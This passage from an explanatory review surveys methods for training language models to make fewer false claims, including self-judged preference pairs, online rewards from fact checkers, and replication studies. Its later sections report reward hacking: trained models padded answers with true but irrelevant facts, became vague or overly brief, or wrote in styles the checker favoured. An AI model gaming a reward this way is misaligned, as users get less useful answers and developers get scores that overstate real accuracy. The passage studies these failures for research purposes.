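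Gaps in the reference can also distort the score. Min and colleagues examined 30 claims by the search engine Perplexity AI that human annotators had marked as unsupported. The annotators had rejected seven of them only after reading the whole page, often because the page didn't mention them, as with a claim that a Korean actor had given money to charities. Three more were annotation errors. In one case, Wikipedia did confirm that the writer Zamfir Arbore had worked for a newspaper, but on the newspaper's page, not his own.

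Tian and colleagues limited this problem by choosing only people and medical conditions that had Wikipedia pages, so their results don't show how well the method works on obscure topics, where models make the most errors. Their reference-free version, FactTune-MC, doesn't need such pages.

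## How does a model train on its own judgement of what is true?

A model can judge its own claims in two main ways. It can answer a question about each claim many times, while a program measures how often the answers agree, or it can estimate the probability that the claim is true. FactTune-MC, the reference-free method of Tian and colleagues, uses agreement. *Self-Alignment for Factuality* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2024) trains the model to make better probability estimates, then uses those. Both methods turn the scores into preference pairs for DPO, and both made biographies by Llama models more accurate. But both also relied on other models, and most of the second method's gain on biographies depended on a large set of questions with known answers.

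### FactTune-MC: counting repeated answers

Like the Wikipedia-based FactTune-FS, FactTune-MC starts with several biographies of each person, which GPT-3.5 splits into atomic claims. GPT-3.5 then turns each claim into a question about its key fact. The question has to be specific, such as "What instrument does Yo-Yo Ma play?" If it were "What does Yo-Yo Ma play?", a model might answer "cello" half the time and "basketball" the other half, which would make it look unsure that he plays the cello.

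Llama-1 answers each question 20 times, and a program groups the answers that contain the same words, ignoring minor ones such as "the". The claim's score is the share of answers in the largest group. A biography $y$ with a set of claims $A_y$ gets the average:

$$s_{\text{MC}}(y) = \frac{1}{|A_y|}\sum_{a \in A_y} \max_c \frac{n_c(q_a)}{20}$$

Here $q_a$ is the question made from claim $a$, and $n_c(q_a)$ is the number of answers in group $c$. Pairing and DPO then work as in FactTune-FS.

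The results, as counted by FActScore, compare each model before and after training. The first four rows start from models with supervised tuning only.

| Model and task | Correct claims | Wrong claims | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, biographies | 12.19 → 11.31 | 5.19 → 2.06 | 70.1% → 84.6% |
| Llama-2, medical | 11.75 → 11.41 | 6.75 → 4.80 | 63.5% → 70.4% |
| Llama-1, biographies | 13.78 → 10.59 | 12.16 → 2.94 | 56.8% → 78.3% |
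| Llama-1, medical | 10.75 → 12.31 | 6.31 → 6.88 | 63.0% → 64.2% |
| Llama-2 chat version, biographies | 19.03 → 20.91 | 6.41 → 4.84 | 74.8% → 81.2% |
| Llama-2 chat version, medical | 9.63 → 10.34 | 5.50 → 5.69 | 63.6% → 64.5% |

On Llama-2 biographies, FactTune-MC achieved three-quarters of FactTune-FS's gain without using Wikipedia. But while each biography had on average 3.1 fewer wrong claims, it also had 0.9 fewer correct ones, whereas FactTune-FS had added correct claims. On medical questions the gains were smaller, and in two of the three cases the number of wrong claims rose slightly.

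These pairs were chosen without FActScore, so the model could not exploit the metric's mistakes. But the human check described earlier covered only FactTune-FS.

Tian and colleagues also had GPT-3.5 decide which answers meant the same thing. This worked worse than matching words: in a comparison with 12 answers per question, 79% of biography claims were correct, compared with 84% for word matching. They suspect that word matching always errs in the same direction, while GPT-3.5 errs in both directions and so produces noisier pairs.

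### Agreement on the question instead of the claim

*Atomic Consistency Preference Optimization for Long-Form Question Answering* (Chen, Thirukovalluru and colleagues, 2025) points out a gap in FactTune-MC's score. The score measures how consistently the model answers the question, but not whether the biography gives the same answer.

Suppose one biography states that Ma was born in Paris in 1951 and plays the flute, and another states that he was born in Paris in 1955 and plays the cello. Both lead to the same three questions. If each question has 20 answers, of which 14 are Paris, 12 are 1955 and all 20 are the cello, each biography scores $(0.7 + 0.6 + 1.0)/3 \approx 0.77$. The tie produces no preference pair, even though the second biography is correct and the first has two errors.

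The method probably works anyway because the model often gives inconsistent answers to questions about invented claims. In Tian and colleagues' example biography, Ma also records bestselling albums with the violinist Lang Lang, who is really a pianist. If asked who recorded those albums with Ma, the model would probably give many different answers, so a biography that left the albums out would score higher. Training on such pairs favours subjects on which the model answers consistently, which fits the drop in both wrong and correct claims.

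The gap may matter more for medical answers. Some of the examples given to GPT-3.5 for writing medical questions were yes-or-no questions, such as whether the symptoms of breast cancer include a lump. With only two possible answers, the largest group always contains at least half of the 20 answers. If a response lists a false symptom, 20 answers of "no" give that false claim a perfect score.

### Self-Alignment for Factuality: asking for a verdict

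Zhang and colleagues focused on errors a model makes even though it has learned the right answer, for example when it answers correctly on one attempt and wrongly on the next. They argue that agreement between answers still depends on how well the model generates them, and that the model's direct judgement of whether an answer is true may reflect its knowledge better.

Their self-evaluation prompt, called SELF-EVAL, is the P(True) prompt with several worked examples and an instruction to use internal knowledge. P(True) is the claim's score, and a biography's score is again an average:

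$$s_{\text{SA}}(y) = \frac{1}{|A_y|}\sum_{a \in A_y} P(\text{True} \mid q_a, a)$$

Unlike FactTune-MC's score, this one depends on the claim $a$ as well as the question, so it can separate the flute from the cello.

The example below applies the three steps of the method to a biography of Yo-Yo Ma, using made-up probabilities and ranks.

1. Llama-2 reads five example biographies and the request, then writes 30 biographies of Ma at slightly different temperatures. One of them describes a flutist born in Paris in 1951.
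2. GPT-3.5 extracts the three claims and writes a question for each. A copy of Llama-2, acting as judge, reads each question with its claim and gives P(True) values of 0.8 for Paris, 0.3 for 1951 and 0.1 for the flute. The biography's score is their average, 0.4. Another biography, with Paris, 1955 and the cello, gets 0.8, 0.7 and 0.9, which average 0.8.
3. A program ranks the 30 biographies and treats the top 15 as preferred. The flutist biography comes 24th, so it is the worse response in 15 pairs, one with each preferred biography. DPO then trains Llama-2 on the pairs.

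With $M$ responses to a prompt, a preferred share $\alpha$ and $K$ tied pairs, the number of pairs is

$$\alpha M \times (1-\alpha) M - K$$

For Llama-2, $\alpha$ was 0.5, so each person yielded up to $15 \times 15 = 225$ pairs, and the 50 people in the training set yielded up to 11,250 in total. For the weaker Llama-1, only the top 30% counted as preferred, so each person yielded up to $9 \times 21 = 189$ pairs. Tian and colleagues had a similar number of pairs, but from about six times as many people.

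Short answers don't need to be split into claims, so the judge scores each one whole. In multiple-choice tests the options already exist, so the model doesn't need to generate any. The option the judge scores highest becomes the preferred answer, and DPO trains the model to label that option true and the others false.

### Training the judge with SK-Tuning

In early tests, Llama's P(True) estimates were overconfident. Zhang and colleagues therefore trained the judge before using it, a step they call self-knowledge tuning, or SK-Tuning. They gathered 82,362 questions with known answers, 49,862 from Wikipedia and 32,500 from 17 multiple-choice tasks in BIG-bench, a large collection of difficult tests for language models. The model answered each question 30 times, which produced 2,470,860 training examples. An entailment model compared every answer with the known one and marked it correct if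 the two entailed each other.

For a correct answer the right verdict $r_+$ is "A" (True) and the wrong verdict $r_-$ is "B" (False), and for an incorrect answer it is the other way round. The loss for the judge $\pi_\phi$ is

$$\mathcal{L}_\phi = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\!\left(\log \pi_\phi(r_+ \mid q,a) - \log \pi_\phi(r_- \mid q,a)\right)\right]$$

This loss resembles DPO's but has no reference model. If "A" and "B" share all the probability and the right verdict gets $p$, then $\sigma(\log p - \log(1-p)) = p$, so the loss is $-\log p$. It is 0.22 when $p = 0.8$ and 1.61 when $p = 0.2$. If the judge can't tell a group of answers apart, it minimizes the loss by giving each one a probability of being correct equal to the fraction of the group that is correct, which is what calibration requires.

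That share depends on whether the training data include repeated answers. Suppose the model answers "Where was Yo-Yo Ma born?" with "Paris" 21 times, "Lyon" 6 times and "New York" 3 times. With repeats, 70% of the examples for this question are labelled "True". Without repeats, only one of the three examples is, so the judge learns that the model is usually wrong. *Building Task Bots with Self-learning for Enhanced Adaptability, Extensibility, and Factuality* (Zhang, 2025), a doctoral thesis that includes the same work, reports such an effect, with a judge trained without repeated answers generally underconfident whenever its confidence was below 70%.

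SK-Tuning improved Llama-2's judgement on all five multiple-choice tests. In the AUROC columns, guessing gives 50%. The other columns show the share of questions the model answered correctly.

| Test | AUROC before | AUROC after | Picking a letter | Highest P(True), before | Highest P(True), after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 51.3% | 59.0% | 25.5% | 32.6% | 44.0% |
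| Everyday knowledge (CommonSenseQA) | 79.8% | 84.7% | 54.3% | 65.0% | 70.4% |
| Elementary science (OpenBookQA) | 71.7% | 75.7% | 55.0% | 65.4% | 67.4% |
| US medical exams (MedQA) | 52.8% | 60.4% | 30.7% | 29.7% | 36.4% |
| 57 academic and other subjects (MMLU) | 59.5% | 67.1% | 44.8% | 43.3% | 49.9% |

Before tuning, the judge did little better than guessing on questions about misconceptions and on medical exams. After tuning, it still ranked a wrong TruthfulQA answer above the right one about 41% of the time. It may do even worse on biographies, where the model judges its own claims. These tests supplied the wrong answers, and Kadavath and colleagues found that a model has more trouble judging its own answers than those of smaller models.

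The baseline in these accuracy figures picks a lettered option instead of writing an answer. This weakens the figures as evidence that evaluating facts is easier than generating them, which is how Zhang and colleagues read them. On the medical exams and MMLU, judging options one at a time was also slightly less accurate than picking a letter until SK-Tuning improved the judge.

### What self-alignment changed

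The main results for Llama-2 7B include the method with and without SK-Tuning, and the researchers' own version of FactTune-MC, which they tested only on biographies.

| Model | TruthfulQA, multiple choice | TruthfulQA, truthful and informative | Correct claims per biography | Wrong claims per biography | Biography precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained Llama-2 | 28.9% | 39.0% | 8.84 | 12.65 | 40.5% |
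| FactTune-MC | – | – | 12.64 | 16.16 | 42.7% |
| Self-alignment, untuned judge | 43.2% | 41.1% | 8.46 | 11.17 | 42.7% |
| Self-alignment with SK-Tuning | 44.1% | 53.4% | 12.12 | 14.44 | 46.5% |

The full method raised biography precision by 6 points, but errors per biography also rose, from 12.65 to 14.44, because the biographies grew by about five claims. Roughly two-thirds of the added claims were correct. With Llama-1, precision rose from 30.7% to 38.3% and errors fell from 16.92 to 13.49, so the method does not always increase errors.

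One published example suggests that some biographies also became vaguer. The original Llama-2 biography of the rapper Waka Flocka Flame gives an exact birth date, an album's chart position and a Grammy nomination. The trained model's version replaces these with the general claims that he released "several more successful songs and albums" and is known for energetic performances. Such claims are less likely to be wrong, so they can raise the average score.

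The multiple-choice result needs careful reading because the method of choosing an answer changed along with the model. The pretrained model's answer was the option with the highest probability as text, while the trained model's was the option with the highest P(True). Before any self-alignment, the SK-Tuned judge picked the right option 44.0% of the time, nearly the same as the final model's 44.1%, so self-alignment mostly transferred the judge's ability to another copy of the model. The untuned judge scored only 32.6%, but the model trained on its verdicts scored 43.2%, a larger gain over its judge.

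When the model had to write its own answers to TruthfulQA questions, the share that were truthful rose only from 50.4% to 55.1%, while the share that were both truthful and informative rose from 39.0% to 53.4%. About two-thirds of the second increase came from a drop in truthful but uninformative answers, such as "I have no comment".

Zhang and colleagues also examined 100 answers that were still wrong after training. Some repeated superstitions, such as the belief that crossing paths with a black cat brings bad luck. Others accepted a false premise. When asked what link Andrew Wakefield's fraudulent paper on autism had confirmed, the model named the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine. The researchers suspect that such errors come from the pretraining text, and they suggest training on high-quality data annotated by people. A judge trained on the same pretraining text will tend to make the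 same errors.

### Why FactTune-MC did worse in the second study

FactTune-MC raised Llama-2's biography precision by 14.5 points in Tian and colleagues' original study but by only 2.2 points in Zhang and colleagues' second study. In the second study, Llama-1's precision barely changed, from 30.7% to 30.9%, while errors rose from 16.92 to 21.33 per biography. Zhang and colleagues suspect they used too few training prompts, since theirs covered 50 people and the original study's covered 296.

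This is plausible, but the two studies differ in other ways. Tian and colleagues chose well-known people and started from a model with supervised tuning. Zhang and colleagues started from a pretrained model and took their names from Min and colleagues' list, which includes obscure people. A model has learned little about such people, so training has less knowledge to bring out.

More data might not have helped much either, though the evidence comes from adding preference pairs, which is different from adding people. *Beyond Under-Alignment* (2024) trained Llama-2-Chat on different numbers of factual preference pairs. As the number of pairs grew, accuracy on biographies soon levelled off, and results on another set of questions, KUQA, fell sharply.

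A comparison within the second study is more informative, because the same researchers tested the methods on the same model. FactTune-MC and self-alignment with the untuned judge reached the same biography precision, 42.7%, although the FactTune-MC biographies were longer. On open-ended TruthfulQA questions, Zhang and colleagues tried another agreement-based method, which prefers the largest group of answers with the same meaning. With this method, 42.3% of the model's answers were truthful and informative, compared with 41.1% with the untuned judge. The model's verdicts were therefore no better than agreement as a training signal until SK-Tuning improved them.

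SK-Tuning also accounts for most of the method's gain on biographies. The untuned judge raised Llama-2's precision by 2.2 points, and SK-Tuning added another 3.8. For Llama-1, the untuned judge added 0.6 points and SK-Tuning another 7.0.

### Did the training and test prompts overlap?

Both studies tested their models on prompts that were not used in training. Tian and colleagues tested on 59 people and 50 medical conditions that were not in their training data. Zhang and colleagues used 50 people for training, 33 for validation and 100 for testing, and split TruthfulQA into 41 questions for training, 41 for validation and 735 for testing. The test prompts were of the same kind as the training prompts, so the main results show improvement on new people and questions but do not measure it on new types of task.

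Zhang and colleagues do not name the 17 BIG-bench tasks used in SK-Tuning, so some of the questions may resemble those in TruthfulQA or the other tests. The Wikipedia questions may also have covered people in the biography test. Any such overlap should have little effect on the biographies, because the judge and the model that writes them are separate copies. Facts the judge learned could influence the writer only through the ranking of biographies of the 50 training people.

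### What came from outside the model

Zhang and colleagues describe their framework as working "without the need for external knowledge or human intervention", which is true of the step where the judge scores a biography but not of the whole procedure.

| Step | FactTune-MC | Self-Alignment for Factuality |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the prompts | GPT-3.5 | Existing lists of people and questions |
| Example biographies for the model to follow | A few-shot prompt | Five texts by GPT-4 |
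| Writing the candidate biographies | Llama-1 | The model being trained |
| Splitting them into claims | GPT-3.5 | GPT-3.5 |
| Turning claims into questions | GPT-3.5 | GPT-3.5 |
| Scoring the claims | Repeated answers from Llama-1 | P(True) from a copy of the model |
| Training the judge | None | 82,362 questions with known answers, plus an entailment model to grade the responses |

GPT-3.5 extracted the claims and wrote a question for each, but it did not decide which claims were true. Chen and colleagues estimate that extracting a claim and writing its question takes about two calls. Zhang and colleagues found 208 claims in a sample of ten biographies. At that rate, 30 biographies for each of 50 people would have needed more than 60,000 calls. Zhang and colleagues checked the 208 claims by hand, judged only eight ambiguous, and found no faults in the questions. Even so, GPT-3.5 had turned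 the claim that the footballer Ko Itakura "started his professional career" into a question about when he started it. The claim gives no date, so it doesn't answer the question, and it is unclear what P(True) would measure.

The wording of questions can also affect the scores directly. *Factual Confidence of LLMs* (2024) found that a model's confidence in a fact can change when the same question is reworded. GPT-3.5 worded the questions in both methods, so it had some influence on which biographies the model learned to prefer.

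The known answers in SK-Tuning are the largest outside contribution, because the judge learns from them which of its beliefs are right. Using them is defensible, partly because they came from general question sets, so nobody had to label the biographies or the TruthfulQA questions used for training, and developers could reuse the same judge on other subjects. SK-Tuning also made only one pass through the data, at a low learning rate, which limits how many new facts the judge could memorize. It may therefore have mainly helped the judge use what it already knew, although the experiments don't separate this from learning new facts.

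Other work also suggests that good confidence estimates need labelled answers. *Factual Confidence of LLMs* found that, across eight models, a probe trained on labelled examples gave the most reliable estimates. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*, train a small reward model on claims that the base model wrote and a program checked against Wikipedia. They describe the resulting rewards as "derived entirely from the base model's internal knowledge", although the labels of true and false come from Wikipedia.

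### Later replications and extensions

A later test of factuality tuning on a newer model found much smaller gains. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *On-Policy Self-Alignment with Fine-grained Knowledge Feedback for Hallucination Mitigation*, applied the approach of Tian and colleagues to the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B. Biography precision rose from 48.7% to 50.6%, and precision on two sets of questions barely changed. They report one DPO version and do not distinguish FactTune-FS from FactTune-MC, so the result is a reason for caution about the general approach but does not directly test self-judgement. They also call their own method "self-alignment", but its model judges claims against Wikipedia passages.

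Chen and colleagues call the reference-free versions of both earlier methods "not truly self-supervised", and their alternative, ACPO, does not use GPT-3.5. It treats each sentence as a claim. The model writes 30 responses to a prompt, and a small language model groups sentences with similar meanings across the responses. A response gains one point for each sentence whose group contains at least two sentences, and loses one point for every other sentence. The responses with the highest and lowest totals form a preference pair. Scoring the responses took 3.3 seconds per prompt, compared with 1,376 seconds for a procedure in which GPT-4 extracted and verified the claims.

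Chen and colleagues trained two instruction-tuned models on general factual prompts and tested them on biographies. Precision rose from 55.9% to 58.0% for Llama 3 8B and from 41.7% to 51.8% for Microsoft's smaller Phi-3. Llama 3's biographies also grew from 61 to 68 claims, so they probably contained slightly more errors, as Llama-2's had under Self-Alignment for Factuality. Phi-3's biographies shrank from 88 to 67 claims, losing many errors and a few correct claims.

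ACPO did better than FactAlign, which trains on checks against Wikipedia, in three of four comparisons. Chen and colleagues did not compare ACPO directly with the two earlier self-judging methods, because they could not get the code for Self-Alignment for Factuality, and FactTune would have needed two million GPT-3.5 calls on their training set. It is therefore unclear whether the simpler scoring reduces accuracy.

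Chen and colleagues also trained Phi-3 for a second round on its own new responses. The responses were more consistent with each other than after the first round, but biography precision fell from 51.8% to 48.2%, still above the untrained model's 42.9% in the same test. They attribute the drop to overfitting on the training prompts.

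## What changes when fact checks reward the model during training?

When a fact checker scores a model's new answers throughout training, the model learns from its current mistakes instead of from a fixed set of old ones. In experiments from 2025 and 2026, this sharply reduced false claims in long answers. It also gave models more chances to exploit whatever the checker ignores. Some learned to write very little, and others to add true statements that had little to do with the question.

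FactTune and FLAME took their preference pairs from models that had not yet gone through preference training. As training changed a model, those pairs covered its errors less and less well. Online training avoids this by scoring new answers from the current model.

Developers had already used online training to build reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before answering, but they mostly rewarded correct math and working code. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, found that two of these models were less accurate in long answers than similar models without such training. Across six sets of prompts, factual precision averaged 44.7% for the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 against 55.0% for DeepSeek-V3, and 38.3% for the reasoning model QwQ-32B against 51.4% for Qwen 2.5 32B. QwQ made more correct claims per answer than Qwen 2.5 (27.3 against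 21.9), but R1 made fewer than V3 (27.0 against 30.7). All four models are now old. The researchers suspect that the reasoning models were less accurate because their training didn't target factuality, so they tried rewarding it directly.

### Making the checker fast enough

Their reward uses VeriScore, a checker that Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024) designed for long answers on any topic. Many answers contain advice, opinions and examples as well as factual claims, so VeriScore extracts only verifiable claims, whereas FActScore treats every claim as something to verify. According to *VeriFastScore* (2025), a verifiable claim describes a single event or state, with enough detail about time, place and so on to identify it, and a reliable source could confirm it. For example, "Yo-Yo Ma was born in Paris in 1955" is verifiable, but "his playing is deeply moving" is not. VeriScore then searches the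 web for each claim and uses a language model to check whether the results support it.

The original program took about two minutes per answer because it did most of this work in sequence. That is fast enough for a test but too slow for online training. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues used about 4,000 prompts with four answers each, and checking those 16,000 answers one at a time at that speed would take about 22 days.

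They cut the time to under five seconds, mostly by doing work in parallel. Their version sends all the sentences of an answer to the claim extractor at once, runs the web searches simultaneously, then verifies all the claims together. This required 32 high-end graphics processors for the checker, compared with 40 for the training itself.

### A reward with three parts

For an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$, let $T$ be the number of claims that VeriScore extracts and $F$ the number it finds support for. The reward is

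$$R(y \mid x) = \frac{F}{T+1} + \lambda \log(1+F) + \mu\,\mathbb{1}[y \text{ is better than } y_{\text{ref}}]$$

The first term is factual precision, with 1 added to the denominator so that an answer with no claims scores 0. The second rewards detail, and the logarithm makes each further correct claim worth less than the one before. The third is meant to keep the answer relevant and useful, and uses the untrained model as a judge to compare the answer with $y_{\text{ref}}$, an answer from a reference model. The weights $\lambda$ and $\mu$ set the importance of detail and relevance. An answer that does not separate its reasoning from its final text in the required format gets −1 instead.

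Suppose one biography makes five claims, all correct, and another makes 50 claims, of which 40 are correct. Suppose also that the judge prefers only the longer one to the reference answer.

| Weights | Short answer, 5 of 5 correct | Long answer, 40 of 50 correct |
|---|---|---|
| Precision only ($\lambda = 0$, $\mu = 0$) | 0.83 | 0.78 |
| With a little weight on detail ($\lambda = 0.01$, $\mu = 0$) | 0.85 | 0.82 |
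| With more weight on detail ($\lambda = 0.1$, $\mu = 0$) | 1.01 | 1.16 |
| With relevance but not detail ($\lambda = 0$, $\mu = 0.1$) | 0.83 | 0.88 |

When the reward measures only precision, the short biography scores higher. The longer one scores higher if the reward gives enough weight to detail, or if it includes the relevance term and the judge rates the longer answer better.

The 1 in the denominator also discourages very short answers, since an answer with a single correct claim scores only 0.5. At a constant precision of 80%, the first term rises from 0.67 for five claims to 0.78 for 50. As Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) point out in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, the reward therefore favors more claims even when $\lambda$ is zero.

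### How the model exploited an incomplete reward

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B in two stages. They first had it imitate the most precise of ten answers to each of about 3,000 prompts, which also taught it the format for reasoning. They then trained it online with a variant of GRPO that does not divide by the standard deviation of the rewards, so a tiny gap between rewards no longer produces a large update.

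The table gives averages over the six sets of prompts. The win rate is how often GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answer to the untrained model's.

| Reward | Precision | Supported claims per answer | Unsupported claims per answer | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail ($\lambda = 0.01$) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
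| Precision and relevance ($\mu = 0.1$) | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three, $\lambda = 0.01$ | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three, $\lambda = 0.1$ | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

The second reward in the table had the lowest win rate, although it looks best on precision and detail alone. This happened because the model raised both numbers with general statements that were true but less relevant to the question. Adding relevance to the precision reward lowered precision by 1.6 points and raised the win rate by 11 points. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues chose that version as their main model, so the final reward gives no explicit weight to detail.

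In an extreme case from an early experiment, the model was asked who Leon Wildes was. It answered that he was an immigration attorney and that details of his work were not readily available, then gave many correct facts about immigration law. The answer scored well on precision and detail even though it contained almost no information about Wildes.

The formula for the first term shows why adding claims can raise the score. If the checker would accept one more claim with probability $p$, adding it changes the expected score from $F/(T+1)$ to $(F+p)/(T+2)$, which is an increase whenever $p$ is greater than $F/(T+1)$. A biography with 5 supported claims out of 15 scores 0.31, so adding a guess with a 40% chance of being right raises its expected score. Adding 20 textbook facts about immigration law would raise the score to $25/36 \approx 0.69$.

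VeriScore has no defense against claims that are irrelevant to the prompt. An earlier checker, SAFE, discards them, but Amatya and colleagues report that VeriScore's designers left this step out because they considered it harmful: it also removed many claims worth checking.

The relevance term explains part of the main online model's advantage over offline training. The researchers trained another version offline, using DPO on pairs chosen for precision without regard to relevance. It reached 67.8% precision but a win rate of only 37.8%, compared with 54.4% for the main online model. The online model trained on precision alone is a closer match to the DPO version, and its win rate was 43.5%. By that comparison, online training added about 6 points to the win rate and 2 points to precision, while the relevance term added another 11 points to the win rate.

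All these figures come from automated judges. For the final tests, the team used the original VeriScore instead of their fast version, and a stronger judge than the one used in the reward. Both choices make it less likely that the model merely learned the quirks of one program. The team did no human evaluation because of the cost.

### An all-or-nothing reward

*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025) takes a different approach to reward hacking. Its binary retrieval-augmented reward, or Binary RAR, is 1 if a checker finds no contradiction between the answer and a set of retrieved documents, and 0 otherwise. An answer with one detected error therefore scores the same as an answer with twenty.

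The procedure has four steps:

1. Before training, a program collects up to ten web pages for each prompt by searching with the answer that came with that prompt in the dataset. Prompts with fewer than three pages drop out.
2. During training, the current policy writes a group of answers.
3. For each answer, a keyword search picks the eight most relevant passages from the stored pages.
4. Qwen3-32B, a larger model from the same family as the policy, reads the whole answer with the passages and looks for contradictions. GRPO then updates the policy.

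Storing the pages in advance avoids web searches during training, and checking the whole answer at once avoids splitting it into claims. The checker therefore handled two to four times as many answers as a VeriScore reward in the same time.

The main experiments used Qwen3-8B, a reasoning model that had completed its ordinary training. In the table, a claim counts as false if the retrieved evidence did not support it. The ability score is the average result on ten tests of instruction following, knowledge, reasoning and coding.

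| Training | False claims, biographies | False claims, other topics | AlpacaEval win rate | Ability score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.2% | 47.6% | 54.7% | 61.6 |
| DPO on VeriScore pairs | 66.9% | 39.8% | 53.0% | 61.2 |
| Online, overall quality reward | 80.4% | 50.3% | 55.0% | 60.6 |
| Online, VeriScore reward | 51.7% | 29.5% | 42.2% | 59.6 |
| Online, Binary RAR | 45.8% | 29.2% | 53.9% | 62.2 |

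Averaged over the two kinds of prompt, the rate of false claims fell from 61.9% to 37.5% with Binary RAR and to 40.6% with VeriScore. The two rewards differed more in their effect on general usefulness, as measured by the AlpacaEval win rate, which fell by 12.5 points with VeriScore and 0.8 with Binary RAR. Rewarding overall quality, as scored by a language model, made false claims slightly more common.

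This comparison may be unfair to VeriScore, because Chen, Asai and colleagues mention no relevance term in their VeriScore reward, and the Meta experiments had already shown that precision without relevance makes answers less useful. The trained model also showed a familiar tendency to write in generalities and include correct but irrelevant facts.

Binary RAR removes the incentive for such padding. It gives an answer the maximum score if the check finds no errors and 0 otherwise, however many correct facts the answer contains. Adding another safe fact therefore can't raise the score and may introduce an error.

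Other versions of the reward show that using only two scores is not enough by itself. When the researchers gave 1 to answers with a VeriScore above 0.5 and 0 to the rest, the trained model's answers still became less useful. Rewarding the share of claims without contradictions led to correct but less relevant statements. When the Binary RAR checker instead rated answers from 0 to 10, the model learned to write in styles the checker favored. The researchers conclude that Binary RAR works because it scores the whole answer and rewards it only if the checker detects no errors.

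### The pressure towards short answers

An all-or-nothing reward gives the model a strong incentive to say less. If each claim is wrong with probability $e$, independently of the others, an answer with $n$ claims is entirely correct with probability $(1-e)^n$.

| Error rate per claim | 10 claims all correct | 50 claims all correct |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 82% | 36% |
| 10% | 35% | 0.5% |

At a 10% error rate, the reward also gives almost no guidance on long answers. In a group of eight answers with 50 claims each, all eight would contain an error 96% of the time. Every reward would then be 0, and GRPO would get no training signal from the group.

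The KL penalty limits the pressure towards brevity. Under the formula given earlier, the best policy multiplies the starting model's probability of each answer by $\exp(r/\beta)$ and then rescales. Every answer that passes the check has $r = 1$, so the probabilities of these answers change by the same factor and keep their original proportions. The ideal result is therefore close to the starting model with its failed answers removed.

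Suppose the starting model writes 10-claim and 50-claim answers equally often, with an error rate of 2% per claim. After training, the short answers would make up $0.82/(0.82+0.36) \approx 69\%$ of the total. With an error rate of 10%, they would make up more than 98%. The model should therefore shorten its answers most on the topics it knows least about.

Real training can depart from this ideal. In one test with a penalty coefficient of 0.001, the model learned to give brief, uninformative answers that contained few errors because they made few claims. Raising the coefficient to 0.003 prevented this. The best setting seems to depend on the model, since the final version of Qwen3-8B used 0.001. The researchers also planned to stop training if the score on any ability test fell by more than 10%.

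The reward also helps by counting a claim as an error only if the retrieved passages contradict it, so the model isn't penalized for a true detail that they don't mention. VeriScore would count the same detail as unsupported. But an invented detail also passes if the passages don't cover it. This leniency did not inflate the results in the table, because the final tests required evidence for each claim.

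The model's biographies shrank from 30.0 claims to 13.6, but the number of correct claims only fell from 8.8 to 8.6. Almost all the claims it dropped were therefore false or unsupported. The same reward taught the model to answer short questions with "I don't know" more often, because that answer doesn't contradict anything.

### Do the gains hold up in other experiments?

Two later studies retrained models with these rewards and found smaller gains. *Only Say What You Know* (Luo, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tested both rewards on four models. Its score combines precision with the number of correct claims, counted up to a target for each set of prompts, so an answer can't score well just by being short. The last column shows results for the paper's own method, which does not use reinforcement learning.

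| Model | Before | VeriScore reward | Binary RAR | Their method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 60.6 | 59.9 | 59.7 | 63.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 65.6 | 65.2 | 65.8 | 69.1 |
| Qwen3-14B | 67.5 | 69.2 | 68.5 | 73.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 61.5 | 68.0 | 68.1 | 71.8 |

Both rewards clearly helped Llama but had little effect on the two smaller Qwen models, including the one that had improved a lot in the original Binary RAR experiments. The two rewards performed about equally well, but the score doesn't measure relevance or general usefulness, the areas where Binary RAR had shown its main advantage.

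Luo and colleagues used fact checks to label the steps in a model's reasoning as reliable or unreliable. GPT-5 then rewrote the final answers using only the reliable steps, and the model learned to imitate both the labels and the revised answers. This method did better than either online reward on all four models. So far, the evidence does not show that a fact checker has to reward a model online to be useful, although this method needed a much stronger model to rewrite the answers.

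Amatya and colleagues tried to reproduce five factuality methods, including the three-part reward. Their first run with that reward left out its relevance term. Precision on biographies rose only from 35.8% to 36.9%. The original study, which included the term, had reported a rise from 25.9% to 47.1%. The number of correct claims fell slightly instead of rising. A second run with the full reward gave similar results. However, each run had only 400 training steps, about a tenth of the original number, and updated a small set of added parameters instead of the whole model. The researchers describe the result as a test of that reduced budget, not of the method.

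None of the five methods substantially improved Llama 3.1 8B when all were tested in the same way. As a group, online methods did no better than offline ones. The training runs were again small, with one run per method.

The researchers retrained one of the five, FLAME, at its full size of 70 billion parameters. It was still more accurate on biographies than the standard recipe, but by 2.6 points rather than the published 5.6. A GPT-4 judge preferred its answers only 37.7% of the time, compared with 51.2% in the original study. The claim that FLAME improves accuracy without making answers less helpful therefore did not hold up, although they had to use substitutes for some unreleased components and a newer judge.

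Their analysis of the three-part reward supports the concern about irrelevant facts. The reward rose with the number of true but irrelevant claims in a biography, even though it included a relevance term, because precision had far more influence on the total. About 36% of the trained model's biographies contained such claims, which was at the low end of the range for the methods tested, so the short training run probably did not cause them. A longer run would have given the model more opportunity to exploit the reward.

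The study also measured VeriScore's reliability. Two of the researchers labeled 300 claims by hand, and VeriScore matched their consensus on 84%. Where the two had agreed from the start, VeriScore was correct on 97% of the claims it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected. A model trained on its verdicts would therefore lose reward for many true claims, probably most often for facts that are hard to find online. The scoring is also noisy. When the researchers scored the same answers twice, VeriScore extracted an identical list of claims less than half the time.

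### What developers disclose

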